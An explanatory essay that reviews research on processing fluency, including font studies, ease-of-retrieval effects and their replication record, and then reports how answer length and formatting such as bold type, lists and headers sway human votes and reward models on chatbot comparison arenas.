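Liking how a sentence looks is different from wanting to act on it. In *If It's Hard to Read, It's Hard to Do*, Song and Schwarz (2008) gave 20 students instructions for an exercise routine in either Arial, a plain font, or Brush, which imitates brush lettering. Another 27 students read a recipe for a Japanese roll in either Arial or Mistral, which looks like handwriting. Another 19 read the recipe and rated how much skill a restaurant cook would need to make it. The table shows the averages, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

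| What students judged | Plain font | Ornate font |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes the exercise would take | 8.2 | 15.1 |
| Willingness to exercise daily | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Minutes the recipe would take | 22.7 | 36.2 |
| Willingness to make the recipe | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Skill a restaurant cook would need | 4.1 | 5.2 |

The students seem to have mistaken difficulty reading the instructions for difficulty following them. They remembered the details about equally well in either font, although the memory test had only two questions. The effects look large, but the estimates are imprecise. The font changed willingness to exercise by 0.95 standard deviations, and with about ten students in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 1.9.

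Ease isn't always an advantage. A home cook may prefer a recipe that seems simple, but a restaurant customer may pay more for a dish that seems to need skill. In one study, people expected amusement rides with hard-to-pronounce names to be more exciting than those with easy names, and also more likely to make them sick. A polished answer could similarly make a difficult problem look trivial, and a rater might or might not count that in the answer's favour.

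Fonts can also affect choices. In 2007 Nathan Novemsky and colleagues described two cordless phones to people in an easy or a difficult font. With the easy font, 17 per cent put off choosing, compared with 41 per cent with the difficult one. When the experimenter said that the font might make the text hard to read, only 16 per cent of people given the difficult font put off choosing. Pointing out the source of the difficulty was enough to remove the effect here, whereas in the music experiment people discounted only the pleasant feeling. This may be because people judge how hard a choice is directly from how hard it feels, but judge how much they like a picture from the pleasure they feel.

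Two other lines of work are closer to what raters do, because participants evaluated a piece of writing or its author. In 2010 Rainer Greifeneder and colleagues reported that people rated essays more favourably when the handwriting was more legible. But handwriting may also be evidence of how much care the writer took, which a chatbot's neat headings are not.

In 2006 Daniel Oppenheimer reported that needlessly long words made readers think an author less intelligent. One of his methods, as Kostyk, Leonhardt and Niculescu (2019) describe in *Processing fluency scale development for consumer research*, was to replace simple words in dissertation abstracts with more complex ones. Such swaps rarely preserve the meaning exactly, so readers may have been penalising clumsy wording as well as difficulty. Either way, a chatbot that used inflated vocabulary could sound sophisticated but lose the benefit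 of being easy to read.

Most of this research also has a measurement problem. Kostyk and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that fewer than one in five empirical papers on fluency measured how easy the material felt. The others changed a font or a background and assumed that the feeling changed with it. Song and Schwarz did ask their students, who found the ornate fonts much harder to read.

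Even researchers who ask people how easy something is to process may not be measuring ease alone. The most popular scale with more than one question asks how attractive, how eye-catching and how easy to process something is. Two of the three questions are about looks, so a study using this scale could find a link between ease and liking partly because the scale already measures liking. Kostyk and colleagues showed 134 people an advertisement for a water bottle in high or low contrast. On their own scale, which asks only about difficulty, the high-contrast version scored 6.0 out of 7 for ease and the low-contrast one 5.4. The older, more popular scale didn't detect the difference.

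### Does difficulty make people think harder?

The idea that difficulty prompts careful thought became famous through a 2007 experiment by Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues. They gave 40 Princeton students three short maths problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

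Alter and his colleagues gave students three problems. The half who read them in ordinary black type solved 1.90 on average, while the half who read them in small, pale grey italics solved 2.45. The researchers argued that students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought more deeply. If this explanation is right, polish might make a rater feel that an answer needs no second look.

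The result didn't hold up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original study with 16 attempts to replicate it, with 7,367 people in total. People solved an average of 1.43 problems in the ordinary font and 1.42 in the difficult one. The confidence interval for the difficult font's effect runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, or about 0.05 standard deviations either way. Only the original study found significantly higher scores with the difficult font.

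Meyer and colleagues also suggest that the difficult font may have seemed to help in the original study because the students with the ordinary font happened to do unusually badly on one of the three problems. The two groups did about equally well on the other two. The problem that separated them asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Sixteen of the 20 students with the difficult font solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 with the ordinary font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the ordinary-font group had solved it too, the original study would have had a p-value of 0.36.

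Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley replied that a difficult font could help only people able to solve the problems. Meyer and colleagues tested this and found that the font made no difference to Yale students or to people who scored well on a test of abstract reasoning. In two of the studies, participants learned which tempting answers were wrong and could try again. The 2,145 who then solved all three problems clearly had the ability, but the difficult font hadn't helped them on their first attempt.

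In the largest study, people rated the difficult font 3.7 out of 5 for reading difficulty, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary font, so the lack of effect was not due to the font being too easy to read. That study supplied about 70 per cent of all participants, so the combined average mostly reflects one group of online workers. But the results were also close to zero in laboratories and in public places. The difficult font's slight advantage in public places may have arisen because unmotivated people could see the grey print and walk away, leaving keener people to answer.

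People took slightly longer with the difficult font, 53 seconds against 50, but solved no more problems. A rater who spends longer on a plain answer than on a polished one doesn't necessarily check it better.

Other reasoning tasks have given little more support. In the original paper, Alter and his colleagues reported that difficult fonts helped people judge logical arguments whose conclusions were more or less believable than the logic justified. They gave results for two such arguments and left out four similar ones, which they said were too easy or too hard to show an effect. By 2015, one later study had repeated the finding and four had failed to. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit on either kind of problem, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

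Meyer and colleagues did find a tiny effect on football betting. Gamblers tend to back the favourite even when the terms of the bet cancel out its advantage. Across more than 12,000 responses, 61.5 per cent were for the favourite when the question was in an ordinary font, compared with 60.0 per cent when the font was hard to read. The difference appeared only when answering "yes" meant betting on the favourite. The effect could also mean that people answer more randomly when a question is hard to read.

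Several teams reported that people remember material better in a difficult font, presumably because they read it more slowly, but others have struggled to reproduce this. Remembering an answer better wouldn't necessarily help a rater find its errors.

### Noticing a false assumption

One experiment comes closer than puzzle-solving does to checking someone else's text. Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. In another 2008 paper, Song and Schwarz asked people this question after warning them that some questions might be distorted. When the question was in an easy-to-read font, 7 per cent noticed the mistake, compared with 40 per cent when the font was hard to read.

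Meyer and Frederick tried to replicate this with 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston. With the ordinary font, 69 per cent answered "two" and 17 per cent answered "zero", which would suggest that they had noticed the mistake. With the difficult font, the shares were 66 per cent and 16 per cent. The difference in "two" answers was well within the margin of error of about 8 points.

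But the Boston participants were not warned that a question might contain a mistake. A difficult font might help only people who are already looking for errors. Raters usually know that answers may be wrong, so they are more like Song and Schwarz's participants. The original result therefore still lacks a close replication, which would be cheap to run. A study that included the warning and had about 70 people read each font would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap half the size of the original.

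Researchers could test directly whether polish lowers scrutiny by giving people strong or weak arguments in polished or plain form and seeing whether polish shrinks the strong arguments' persuasive advantage. The maths problems can't test this because they contain no arguments to weigh.

### Headings, lists and bold type

Fonts, contrast and handwriting affect how easily people read text. Headings, bullet points and bold type also affect which words they read first and which they skip.

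Research on learning has tested headings more directly. In 1985 James Hartley and Mark Trueman reported that headings helped schoolchildren recall a text and find information in it. We can't infer from this whether headings make a weak argument more persuasive. Kostyk and two colleagues studied something closer to judgments of quality, in experiments on product ratings like those on Amazon and TripAdvisor. People trusted the ratings more, and were more willing to buy, when the format was easier to process. But a few numbers are much simpler than a paragraph of reasons. Together, these findings are a weak basis for predicting how layout affects judgments of an explanation.

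Font studies can't show how layout affects a rater's scrutiny, because an ornate font makes every sentence harder to read, while layout affects some sentences more than others. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about ending a lease, and the answer gives the wrong notice period. A rater who knows the rule may spot the mistake immediately if it appears under the heading "Notice period", but might never reach it in a long block of text. Bullet points could make mistakes harder to spot if they cut words such as "because" and "unless" that show how one claim depends on another. Bold type could draw the rater's attention to the correct parts of the answer and away from the mistake.

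An invented example shows how these effects could combine with liking. An answer contains 12 claims, one of which may be false, and a rater has time to check four. She gives a plain answer 5 out of 7 if she finds no error and 2 if she finds one. Headings and bold type each add half a point because they make the answer more pleasant to read. Headings also let her work faster, so she can check six claims instead of four. Bold type leads her to check four claims that happen to be true.

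| Layout | Chance of finding the error | Average score if one claim is false | Score if all claims are true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Headings | 1 in 2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Misplaced bold type | None | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Headings make the rater both more generous and better at finding errors. These effects cancel out in the wrong answer's average score, so a researcher who tested only wrong answers would conclude that headings had no effect. Bold type makes the rater just as generous, but she can no longer tell the wrong answer from the right one.

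## How does ease affect confidence in one's own thoughts?

Readers can attach a feeling of ease to their own thoughts as well as to a claim, a text or a task. If reasons for the exam come to Marta quickly, she may take that as a sign that they are good and rely on them more. Ease would then be another source of thought confidence, like nodding or a good mood, and it would increase her confidence in unfavourable thoughts as well as favourable ones.

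Psychologists have mostly tested this by asking people for either a few examples or many, which changes how easily people produce thoughts rather than how easily they read a text. The results apply to a rater reading a chatbot's answer only if both kinds of ease work the same way.

### Six examples or twelve

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the availability heuristic, the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Their experiments couldn't show that ease was responsible. In one, people heard the names of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and reported that the list contained more men. But people also remembered about 50 per cent more of the famous names, so they may have judged by how many men and women they remembered.

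In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested whether people judge themselves by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. They asked 40 female students in Germany to describe 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 when they had behaved unassertively. In pilot tests, most people could easily think of eight or nine examples but struggled to find more than ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness. Those who had described 12 assertive occasions rated themselves as less assertive than those who had described 6, the opposite of what we would expect if they had judged only by what they remembered.

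A second experiment, with 158 students, found the same pattern, although the differences were only about half a point on a nine-point scale. Because people asked for 12 examples might have run out of good ones, judges also rated how typical the last two examples were from 40 of the participants. They rated those at the end of the long lists at least as typical as those at the end of the short ones.

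In the third experiment, described earlier, people stopped relying on ease when something else could explain it. The researchers told some of the 78 students that the music they were hearing helped people remember assertive moments, and told the others that it helped people remember insecure ones. A student who easily found six assertive occasions could credit the music if she believed it brought back assertive moments. If she believed it brought back insecure ones, the ease seemed to come from her own character. Students who struggled to find 12 could blame the music only if they believed it brought back insecure moments.

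The table shows the average ratings, where higher numbers mean more assertive. The first experiment used a scale from 1 to 10 and the third a scale from 1 to 9.

| Experiment | 6 assertive | 12 assertive | 6 unassertive | 12 unassertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Third, music couldn't explain the feeling | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Third, music could explain the feeling | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

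When students could attribute how the task felt to the music, they relied on the number of examples instead. But each group had only nine or ten people, and students in the third experiment did not find 12 examples reliably harder than 6. The evidence that felt ease caused the result therefore comes mainly from the pattern of self-ratings.

In the first experiment, students who recalled 12 unassertive occasions rated themselves a full point more assertive than those who recalled 12 assertive ones. Doubt about their memories doesn't fully explain this, because students who merely doubted their memories should have set them aside, and the two groups would have rated themselves about the same. The students seem to have treated the difficulty of recall as evidence, reasoning that they couldn't be very assertive if examples were so hard to find. In the third experiment, however, the corresponding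 ratings were 4.5 and 4.4, which is what doubt alone would produce. The groups are too small to show which explanation is right.

### Ease as a reason to trust a thought

In 2002 Tormala, Petty and Briñol applied the method to persuasion. In three studies, participants read a persuasive message and then produced either a few or many thoughts for or against it. *Feelings of ease and attitudes toward healthy foods* (Requero, Cancela, Santos and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which undergraduates gave 2 or 10 arguments for a new campus policy. Those who gave 2 liked the policy more than those who gave 10.

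The researchers also asked participants how confident they were in their thoughts. People trusted their thoughts more when they had produced only a few, and this difference statistically accounted for the effect on their attitudes. The researchers proposed that a short list feels easy, that this ease makes the thoughts seem valid, and that thoughts that seem valid have more influence. The evidence for the middle step is weaker because, as in the nodding studies, they only measured confidence.

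They also found the effect mainly among people who were thinking carefully. People who were thinking little relied on the number of thoughts, treating ten reasons as better than two. This fits self-validation theory's condition for thought confidence, but it contradicted earlier work. Two articles from the late 1990s had reported that people relied on ease when a topic did not affect them personally, and on the content of their thoughts when it did. On that view, ease is a shortcut that people who think carefully should need least.

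Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect*, pooled 582 effect sizes from 142 papers and found mixed evidence on whether ease matters more to careful thinkers. Conditions that made people more involved in the topic, which they took to include a high need for cognition, were associated with slightly larger effects of ease. Conditions that encouraged deeper thinking in other ways, such as a sad mood or a stronger wish to be accurate, were associated with smaller effects. So the finding that ease matters mainly to careful thinkers may depend on why they are thinking carefully. A rater who finds a question fascinating and one who fears losing pay for a mistake might both read closely but respond differently to how easily their thoughts come.

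Requero and colleagues tested whether the ease people feel naturally works the same way. They asked 131 high school students in Spain to spend three minutes listing either positive or negative thoughts about the Mediterranean diet. The students then rated the diet and how quickly their thoughts had come to mind. Those who reported more ease had attitudes that matched their thoughts more closely, as the theory predicts. Ease went with more favourable attitudes among those who listed positive thoughts (p = .02), but the link among those who listed negative thoughts was weak and could easily be chance (p = .27).

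Prior opinion alone could produce this crossing pattern, because a student who already likes the diet will find it easier to praise than to criticise. The same is true of the 2002 study that assigned people a side but only measured their confidence.

### What comes to mind when reasons run out

Difficulty may also change which thoughts people have. Suppose Tom has to write ten reasons in favor of the exam. While he searches for the eighth, he keeps remembering friends who had a bad week. Tormala and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Ease of retrieval effects in social judgement* that people who struggle to produce the thoughts they were asked for are more likely to think of opposing ones, and that these unrequested thoughts affect their attitudes.

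This effect could be large. Suppose Tom writes ten favourable reasons but also thinks of four unfavourable ones. His score on the index of valence is (10 − 4)/14, or 0.43. If he writes two favourable reasons and thinks of nothing else, his score is 1. He could like the exam more after the short list even if he trusted all these thoughts completely. A researcher who counted only the requested reasons would see ten favourable thoughts and wrongly conclude that something must have weakened their influence.

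Requero and colleagues report that unrequested thoughts were partly responsible for the effect. Tormala, Petty and Briñol worked on both this explanation and the one based on confidence, and did not treat them as mutually exclusive. A person could have more opposing thoughts and also less confidence in the ones she meant to have. The difference still matters for polished answers, because unrequested thoughts change what a rater thinks about an answer, while confidence changes how much she relies on what she thinks.

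### How much of the effect runs through felt ease?

The two explanations predict different results. If a short list works by feeling easy and so raising confidence, its whole effect should pass through felt ease. Unrequested thoughts, by contrast, could affect attitudes even in people who report no particular strain. Weingarten and Hutchinson distinguished between the explanations with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of asking for few or many examples into an indirect part that passes through reported ease and a direct part that doesn't.

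The analysis used 143 sets of results from experiments that followed the 1991 design and asked for judgments closely tied to what people had recalled. The indirect and direct parts of the effect each had an average correlation of .11, and both favoured short lists. Judging by the number of examples would favour long lists, so it can't explain the direct part. Opposing thoughts are a more likely explanation.

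Poor measurement could also make part of the effect look direct when none of it is. Researchers often measure ease with a single question, which people answer imperfectly. Suppose felt ease carried the entire effect, the length of the list correlated .5 with how easy the task truly felt, and the question had a reliability of .6. The analysis would then attribute only about 53 per cent of the effect to felt ease, close to the share Weingarten and Hutchinson found.

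An opposite error is also possible. Someone who thinks well of herself may say both that she is assertive and that the task was easy, which would make ease look more important than it is. When Weingarten and Hutchinson adjusted for plausible amounts of both errors, the share of the effect that passed through felt ease shrank. They concluded that ease often explains part of the effect but rarely all of it. They did not test whether ease raised thought confidence, and the evidence for that step comes mainly from the researchers who proposed it.

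The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the standard design, the average correlation between a short list and the predicted judgment was .25, or about half a standard deviation. Two corrections for unpublished studies reduced this to .19 and .16, or about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Weighting studies strictly by size gave .14, mainly because a few unpublished studies were far larger than the rest and found little effect. A typical study had 25 people per group, but detecting an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations four times out of five would take roughly 100 to 150 per group.

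Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate* (2021) argues that publication bias can fully explain the 200 significant results in the meta-analysis, so the literature gives no support for the effect. It cites the only registered replication, by Groncki and colleagues, as consistent with that view. Weingarten and Hutchinson had considered this explanation and rejected it because their corrected estimates for the standard design stayed above zero. Even if bias could have produced the published results, the true effect could still be above zero, but the case for it would depend on newer studies with better safeguards.

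Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, studied how people come to like something because they have seen it alongside pleasant things. In two preregistered experiments with 392 people in total, participants recalled few or many of the things they had seen paired with an item, then said how much they liked the item. Recalling fewer felt easier but did not affect liking.

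Researchers have also tried the method on news headlines, asking people for two or six reasons why a headline was true or why it was false. Arguing for or against the headline clearly affected how credible it seemed, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect. People found six reasons harder to produce than two, so a weak manipulation of ease doesn't explain the lack of effect.

### When ease is a bad sign

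If ease affects confidence, the direction of the effect depends on what people think ease means. Most experiments leave participants to assume that easy thoughts are good ones. Briñol, Petty and Tormala tested the opposite assumption in *The Malleable Meaning of Subjective Ease* (2006). Participants produced either 2 or 10 arguments for a proposal they were inclined to oppose. The researchers told half of them that easy thoughts are simple, and that intelligent people often find it harder to produce thoughts because they have more connections between their neurons. They told the rest that ease was a good sign.

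People who thought ease was a good sign were more persuaded by their own arguments after producing 2 than after producing 10. People who thought it was a bad sign showed the reverse. As with trained reversals in judgments of truth, the effect depended on how people interpreted the feeling of ease.

The flattering explanation makes the result somewhat ambiguous. A student who has just struggled through ten arguments, and then hears that bright people struggle, has a reason to feel pleased with herself. That better mood might make her like the proposal more, whatever she thinks of her arguments. Because she argued only in favour, the result doesn't show whether she trusted her thoughts more or was just more favourable in general.

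If the reversal carries over to AI answers, a rater who believes that smooth prose hides weak reasoning could trust her thoughts less when an answer is easy to read. She would then give less weight both to her favourable thoughts about a good answer and to her objections to a bad one, so she would not be harsher on every polished answer.

### From producing thoughts to reading an answer

Weingarten and Hutchinson distinguish the ease of taking in information from the ease of retrieving it, and their meta-analysis covers only the second. They excluded conditions in which people read arguments written by someone else, because those readers had not done the retrieval task themselves. Raters of AI answers are mostly in the same situation, since they spend most of their time reading text they did not write.

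The two kinds of ease may work alike partly because people often can't tell where a feeling of ease came from. Schwarz et al. (2021) note that multitasking, lack of sleep and furrowing one's brow can make material feel harder to process. Similarly, dark type and clear headings might make a rater's thoughts about an answer feel easier. Schwarz (2004), in *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, also treats ease of recall, of thinking and of taking in new information as one family of experiences. He argues that what people conclude from any of them depends on their own theories of how the mind works.

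Some experiments fall between the two kinds of ease. When people wrote about themselves with their non-dominant hand, the shaky writing reduced their trust in what they had written. According to Requero and colleagues, the 2006 research also varied ease through the visual contrast of the writing task. These methods change how thoughts look or feel on the page without asking people for more of them, so they avoid the problem of long lists bringing opposing thoughts to mind. But the participants were reading their own words, and difficulty reading your own writing leads more directly to doubt about your thoughts than difficulty reading someone else's answer does.

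A reader of someone else's text can also attribute the ease to more things, including the truth of the claims, the writer's skill and the pleasure of reading. As Vogel and colleagues found with trivia, people seem to rely more on whichever kind of ease is relevant to the question. A rater might attribute easy reading to good layout and not take it as a sign about her own thoughts.

The experiment suggested earlier, with strong and weak arguments in polished or plain form, could also test this if people listed their thoughts and rated how much they trusted them. If ease of reading raises thought confidence, people given the polished version should trust their thoughts more, favourable or not, even when the thoughts are the same. Until such a test succeeds, the idea that polish makes raters trust their own thoughts is an inference from research on how easily people produce thoughts.

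Some rating tasks do resemble the original experiments in one way. When a rater has to write down her reasons, she is producing thoughts, and the number of reasons the form asks for could affect her verdict. Suppose an answer has two obvious faults. Listing two is easy, but a rater asked for six will struggle, and she may conclude that the answer can't be very bad. Given the evidence above, any such effect is probably small, but a company could avoid the risk by letting raters list as many faults as they find.

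### What polish would do to a rating

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show where a direct push and a rise in confidence lead to different ratings. Let a rater's net thoughts about an answer run from −1, wholly unfavourable, to +1, wholly favourable. Her rating is

rating = confidence × net thoughts + push

where push is whatever polish adds regardless of her thoughts. Her net thoughts are +0.6 for a sound answer and −0.6 for a poor answer whose faults she has noticed. If she misses the faults, the poor answer looks as good as the sound one and her net thoughts are again +0.6. With a plain answer, her confidence is 0.5 and the push is zero.

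| Version of the answer | Sound | Poor, faults noticed | Poor, faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Polish only adds a push of 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Polish only raises confidence to 0.8 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0.48 |

The two accounts differ in the middle column, where a push makes the rater more lenient and confidence makes her harsher. In the last column they give almost the same result, and under both a polished wrong answer scores higher (0.50 or 0.48) than a plain correct one (0.30). A company that looked only at ratings from people who had missed the faults couldn't tell which process was at work.

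Real groups of raters will include both people who notice the faults and people who don't. If 30 per cent notice them, the plain version of the poor answer averages 0.12, a push raises that to 0.32, and greater confidence raises it to 0.19. If 70 per cent notice them, the averages are −0.12 for the plain version, 0.08 with a push and −0.19 with greater confidence. In this example, confidence helps the poor answer when fewer than half the raters notice its faults and hurts it when more than half do, while a push always raises its average by 0.2. Raters who know the subject well are therefore the best group for testing which account is right.

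Polish could also push ratings up directly and raise confidence at the same time. With a push of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.8, the sound answer rises from 0.30 to 0.68, but the poor answer with noticed faults moves only from −0.30 to −0.28 because the two effects nearly cancel. Someone who tested only wrong answers on expert raters would miss both effects, as in the earlier example of headings.

The calculation assumes that polish doesn't change the share of raters who notice the faults, which there is some reason to doubt. Garcia-Marques and Mackie, in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, found that the strength of the arguments affected people's attitudes when the content was new to them, but not when repetition had made the message familiar. People who had seen the message before seem to have examined its arguments less. Formatting may not have the same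 effect as repetition, and the failed attempts to sharpen people's reasoning with difficult fonts suggest that readability alone may do little. But if polish raised confidence to 0.8 and also cut the share of raters who noticed the faults from 70 to 40 per cent, the poor answer would average 0.10 instead of −0.19. It would then score above its plain version, at −0.12, even though every rater who noticed the faults marked it down more heavily.

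## Do raters prefer AI answers for their formatting?

Most of the experiments described so far used trivia, fonts or short persuasive messages. AI companies and public websites have collected hundreds of thousands of votes on real chatbot answers, which researchers have used to estimate how much formatting and length sway people.

### Two answers and one vote

On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. It uses the votes to rank models. AI companies collect similar comparisons from paid raters and use them to train reward models.

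Both uses usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, s:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A's chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength, s_A − s_B. Two equally strong competitors each win half the time, and one whose strength is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time. The difference equals the logarithm of A's odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

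In a ranking, s is a model's score and stays the same in every comparison. Reward models usually take the same form, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes, but their s scores a single answer. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Neither kind of score includes the reason for a rater's choice. If raters like bold type, a model that uses a lot of it will look stronger, and a reward model will learn to give bold answers higher scores.

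### Separating style from strength

Style control adds terms to the formula for the visible differences between the two answers:

log odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or number of headers, measured in standard deviations. Each g is a style coefficient that estimates how strongly that difference predicts which answer raters prefer. Researchers can estimate a model's strength separately from the effect of style because the same model doesn't always write the longer answer.

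Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times, and A writes the longer answer in 800 of those battles. The numbers are invented.

| Battles | Number | A's wins | Log odds of A winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 520 (65%) | 0.62 |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 90 (45%) | −0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 610 (61%) | 0.45 |

When A's answer is longer (z = +1), the difference in strength plus g is 0.62. When B's is longer (z = −1), the difference in strength minus g is −0.20. Solving the two equations gives 0.21 for the difference in strength and 0.41 for g. If the answers were always equally long, A would win about 55 per cent of the time, not 61. Ranking sites multiply strengths by about 174, so a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, style control cuts A's lead from 78 points to 36.

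The calculation counts everything correlated with length as style. If A's longer answers also explain more, some of that 0.41 comes from raters preferring the fuller explanations.

### What the arenas found

Chatbot Arena first tried to control for style in August 2024, in *Does style matter?* by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site. It controlled for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in Markdown, the simple markup that chat apps turn into visible formatting. For each feature, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by their combined total, so 20 extra words matter a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 words, but hardly at all when they have 500 and 520.

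Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28 per cent better odds. Against an equally strong model, the longer answer would win 56 per cent of the time. Lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold (0.019) had little effect once the formula included length. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

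In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the analysis. An AI model graded each answer's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Emojis made almost no difference (−0.004), a very positive tone helped slightly (0.029) and a negative tone hurt slightly (−0.043). The effect of length was still 0.238.

The same post gives unadjusted win rates between tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, but very negative answers also beat negative ones 65 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that tone may partly reflect accuracy. In the post's samples, the negative answer gets a riddle about sisters wrong, while the very negative one correctly says that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Two samples can't show how often this happens, though.

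Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a different way of collecting votes. People use a chat app as they normally would, and the app occasionally asks them to compare the model they are using with another. The answer on the left won 20 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than the other answer, and 67 per cent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These are also raw win rates, so they include the effects of any other differences between models that write long answers and models that write short ones.

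Scale AI published the rankings with and without style control, but not the coefficients. Adjusting for length, Markdown and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. OpenAI's o3 often answered without Markdown, and adjusting for Markdown alone moved it from ninth to fifth.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may see a long wait as a sign of more thorough work. That would be misattribution, but slower models may also give better answers to some questions. In the same report, versions of Claude that spent extra time thinking beat the ordinary versions on difficult questions, though not reliably on easy ones.

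The newest style coefficients for the original four features come from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors to a conference and a website voted on the results. After the first round, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. The estimates use 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second.

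| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | LMArena, 2025 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The estimates in the last two columns are much less precise than the others. The interval for bold runs from 0.03 to 0.45 in the first round and from −0.16 to 0.16 in the second, so the effect may only seem to disappear by chance. Lists are the only feature whose interval stays above zero in both rounds.

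The longer answer won 72 per cent of the decisive votes in the first round. By comparison, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches 57 per cent of the human choices in Chatbot Arena, against 50 per cent for a coin toss.

One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, started with a chatbot whose median answer was only 61 tokens. After the agent received the votes, the median grew to 508 tokens, and the chatbot's gap to NVIDIA's own version of the same model shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Perhaps the very short answers left out things people needed, or perhaps style control's four simple terms don't remove all of the appeal of length. Across the ten chatbots, changes in human ratings were unrelated to changes in benchmark scores.

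### A larger study of French votes

In the largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They measured only what each model had written by the time of the vote. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

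| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and wording as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emojis | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Almost every estimate shrinks as the formula includes more features, because long answers also tend to use bold text and many lists. The estimate for bold shrinks least. In the full formula, length raised the odds that raters preferred an answer by 8.3 per cent, and a varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8 per cent.

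Bold mattered more than length here, whereas length mattered far more in Chatbot Arena. Zilinskas and colleagues compared raw counts, not counts divided by their total, and they warn that the two sets of coefficients aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that French voters care more about bold type.

They also tested readability formulas, which estimate how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences. The scores had little or no connection with the votes. This might suggest that people don't reward answers simply for being easy to read, but a formula can't measure how easy a text felt to a particular reader, and two chatbots' answers to the same question may not differ much in readability.

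The link between bold text and raters' preferences was weaker in longer conversations. In the full formula, one standard deviation more bold went with 15.8 per cent higher odds of an answer being preferred after a single question, and 3.1 per cent after two or more. One explanation is that people rely less on looks once they have seen a model follow instructions and respond to corrections. But people chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed from the start in what they wanted or how carefully they read.

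The link also varied by subject, from 15 per cent better odds for education to 64 per cent for politics, though some groups were small. The estimate for translation, where bold has no obvious use, was negative but could easily be due to chance.

### What reward models and AI judges favour

Companies often replace human raters with an AI judge, a model that reads two answers and picks one. Researchers can test a judge or a reward model more directly than a crowd of visitors because they can show it thousands of edited answers at little expense.

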